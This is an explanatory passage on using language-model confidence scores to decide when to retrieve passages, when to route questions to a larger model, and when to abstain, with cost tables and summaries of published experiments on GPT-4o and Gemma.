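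The researchers let the model answer without passages, then used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as a confidence score to decide whether to supply none, one or five. They compared this with simple policies that ignore the question, such as searching for a random half of the questions, and gave both the same average number of passages. When the limit was half a passage per question, using confidence raised accuracy by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points in all seven settings they tested. When the limit was one passage or more, it helped very little with the small collections but still helped in some of the Wikipedia settings, by up to 5.1 points for the smaller model on TriviaQA. A perfect choice between none and five passages would have reached 68.8% there, roughly 14 points above the best simple policy, so the confidence score achieved about a third of the possible gain. The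 score was little better than chance at choosing between one passage and five.

Comparing methods only by the number of passages they use ignores the time the model takes to write its trial answer. Dong and colleagues found that this took nearly as long as answering with one passage. Suppose an answer takes 1.0 second with a search and 0.9 without. A system that always writes the trial answer first saves time only if it then skips the search on more than 90% of questions. A check that uses only the question and takes 0.03 seconds avoids the wasted answers, but each skipped search saves only 0.1 seconds, so the system still has to skip more than 30% of searches to save time. Neither check is a good way to save time when searching is this fast. Better reasons to use one are to improve accuracy by protecting right answers or to stay within a limit on the number of searches.

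An earlier comparison, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, shows how the answer depends on the questions. They tested 35 methods with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six sets. One simple method searched when the most uncertain token in the model's trial answer was uncertain enough:

| Policy | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: model calls | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: model calls |
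|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 63.6% | 1.0 | 28.6% | 1.0 |
| Always search | 61.0% | 1.0 | 41.0% | 1.0 |
| Search when uncertain | 65.0% | 1.2 | 41.4% | 2.0 |

On TriviaQA, the method searched for 22% of the questions and did better than never searching by only seven questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it searched for 99% of them, so it almost always generated a trial answer and then discarded it. Rowen, a more elaborate method, made 29 to 53 model calls per question on TriviaQA, depending on the version, and scored 65.6%.

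As a compromise between reading only the question and writing a full answer, *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) has the model write only the first few tokens of a draft and averages their uncertainty. This limits the compute needed when answers are long. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) decides whether to retrieve by using the question alone, without running the model that will answer it. That takes even less compute, but it cannot detect what a particular model happens to know.

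### Whether to use a larger model

A system can also send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a larger model. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* tested this on TriviaQA with models of 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, using the small model's Internal Confidence to choose between them. With some thresholds, fewer questions went to the larger model and accuracy did not fall.

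The alternative is to let the small model answer first and pass the question on only if that answer looks doubtful. This wastes the small model's answer on every question that it passes on, but the waste may hardly matter. Suppose a small answer costs 1 unit, the check costs 0.08, as on factual questions, and 40% of questions go to the larger model. The average costs per question, ignoring the small cost of judging an answer, are:

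| Cost of a large answer | Check the question first | Answer with the small model first | Always use the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.48 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 20 | 8.68 | 9.00 | 20 |

Judging the question first is 18% cheaper than judging the answer when the large model costs twice as much as the small one, but only 4% cheaper when it costs twenty times as much. At twenty times the cost, judging the answer would break even if it were accurate enough to send 38% of questions to the large model instead of 40%, with no loss of accuracy. At twice the cost, that share would have to fall from 40% to 24%.

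The small model's confidence isn't enough to decide which questions to pass on, because passing a question on is useless if the larger model also gets it wrong. A score computed from the question alone mainly reflects difficulty that similar models share, so a router that relies on it may pass on many questions that neither model can answer. A better router would estimate both models' success rates and pass on the questions where the larger model's advantage is worth the extra cost.

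### Whether to abstain

Refusing to answer makes sense when a wrong answer does harm. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses W points, and refusing scores 0, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above W/(1 + W). When W is 3, that chance must be above 0.75.

Seeing an answer is valuable only if it can change this decision. For the earlier question whose attempts are equally often 90% and 30% likely to be right, the average value per question for two ideal judges is:

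| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Judging from the question | Judging the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty for an error is small, both judges always answer, and when it is very large, both always refuse. In between, the judge that sees the attempted answer can keep the good attempts and withhold the others. At a penalty of 3, this gains the equivalent of 0.3 right answers per question, but requires generating some answers that are then withheld. For a factual question that takes 122 tokens, the gain is usually worth the extra tokens.

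### Do models act on their own confidence?

A developer could also avoid a separate check by letting the model decline to answer. This works only if the model uses its confidence to decide. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice with four options. They first measured each model's confidence, as the probability of its chosen option, without letting it abstain. They then added a fifth option for abstaining and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

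GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%. It abstained more often when it was less confident, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty did.

The option to abstain still removed more of GPT-4o's right answers (337) than wrong ones (229), so it helped only if a wrong answer did more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one did good. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. GPT-4o's confidence had a reported AUROC of 0.90. With a score that high, answering only the 43% of questions it was most confident about should have made roughly nine in ten of its answers right. The model therefore seems to have used only part of the information in its own probabilities.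 The warning about missing answers may also have led it to abstain for reasons other than doubt.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the result while the model answered other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without this intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

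This shows that the direction controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The direction may therefore partly represent the choice to abstain, in which case adding it would change that choice whatever the model's confidence. The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of the effect came through shifts in confidence, since they measured those shifts by the same two probabilities.

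In a final experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not follow the instruction closely. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma mostly did not follow the instruction until the researchers reworded it. As in Kumaran's study of commitment, stated confidence helped predict what the models would do, although it predicted correctness less well than the option probabilities did. A developer who needs a particular threshold would do better to read the confidence score and apply the threshold in code.
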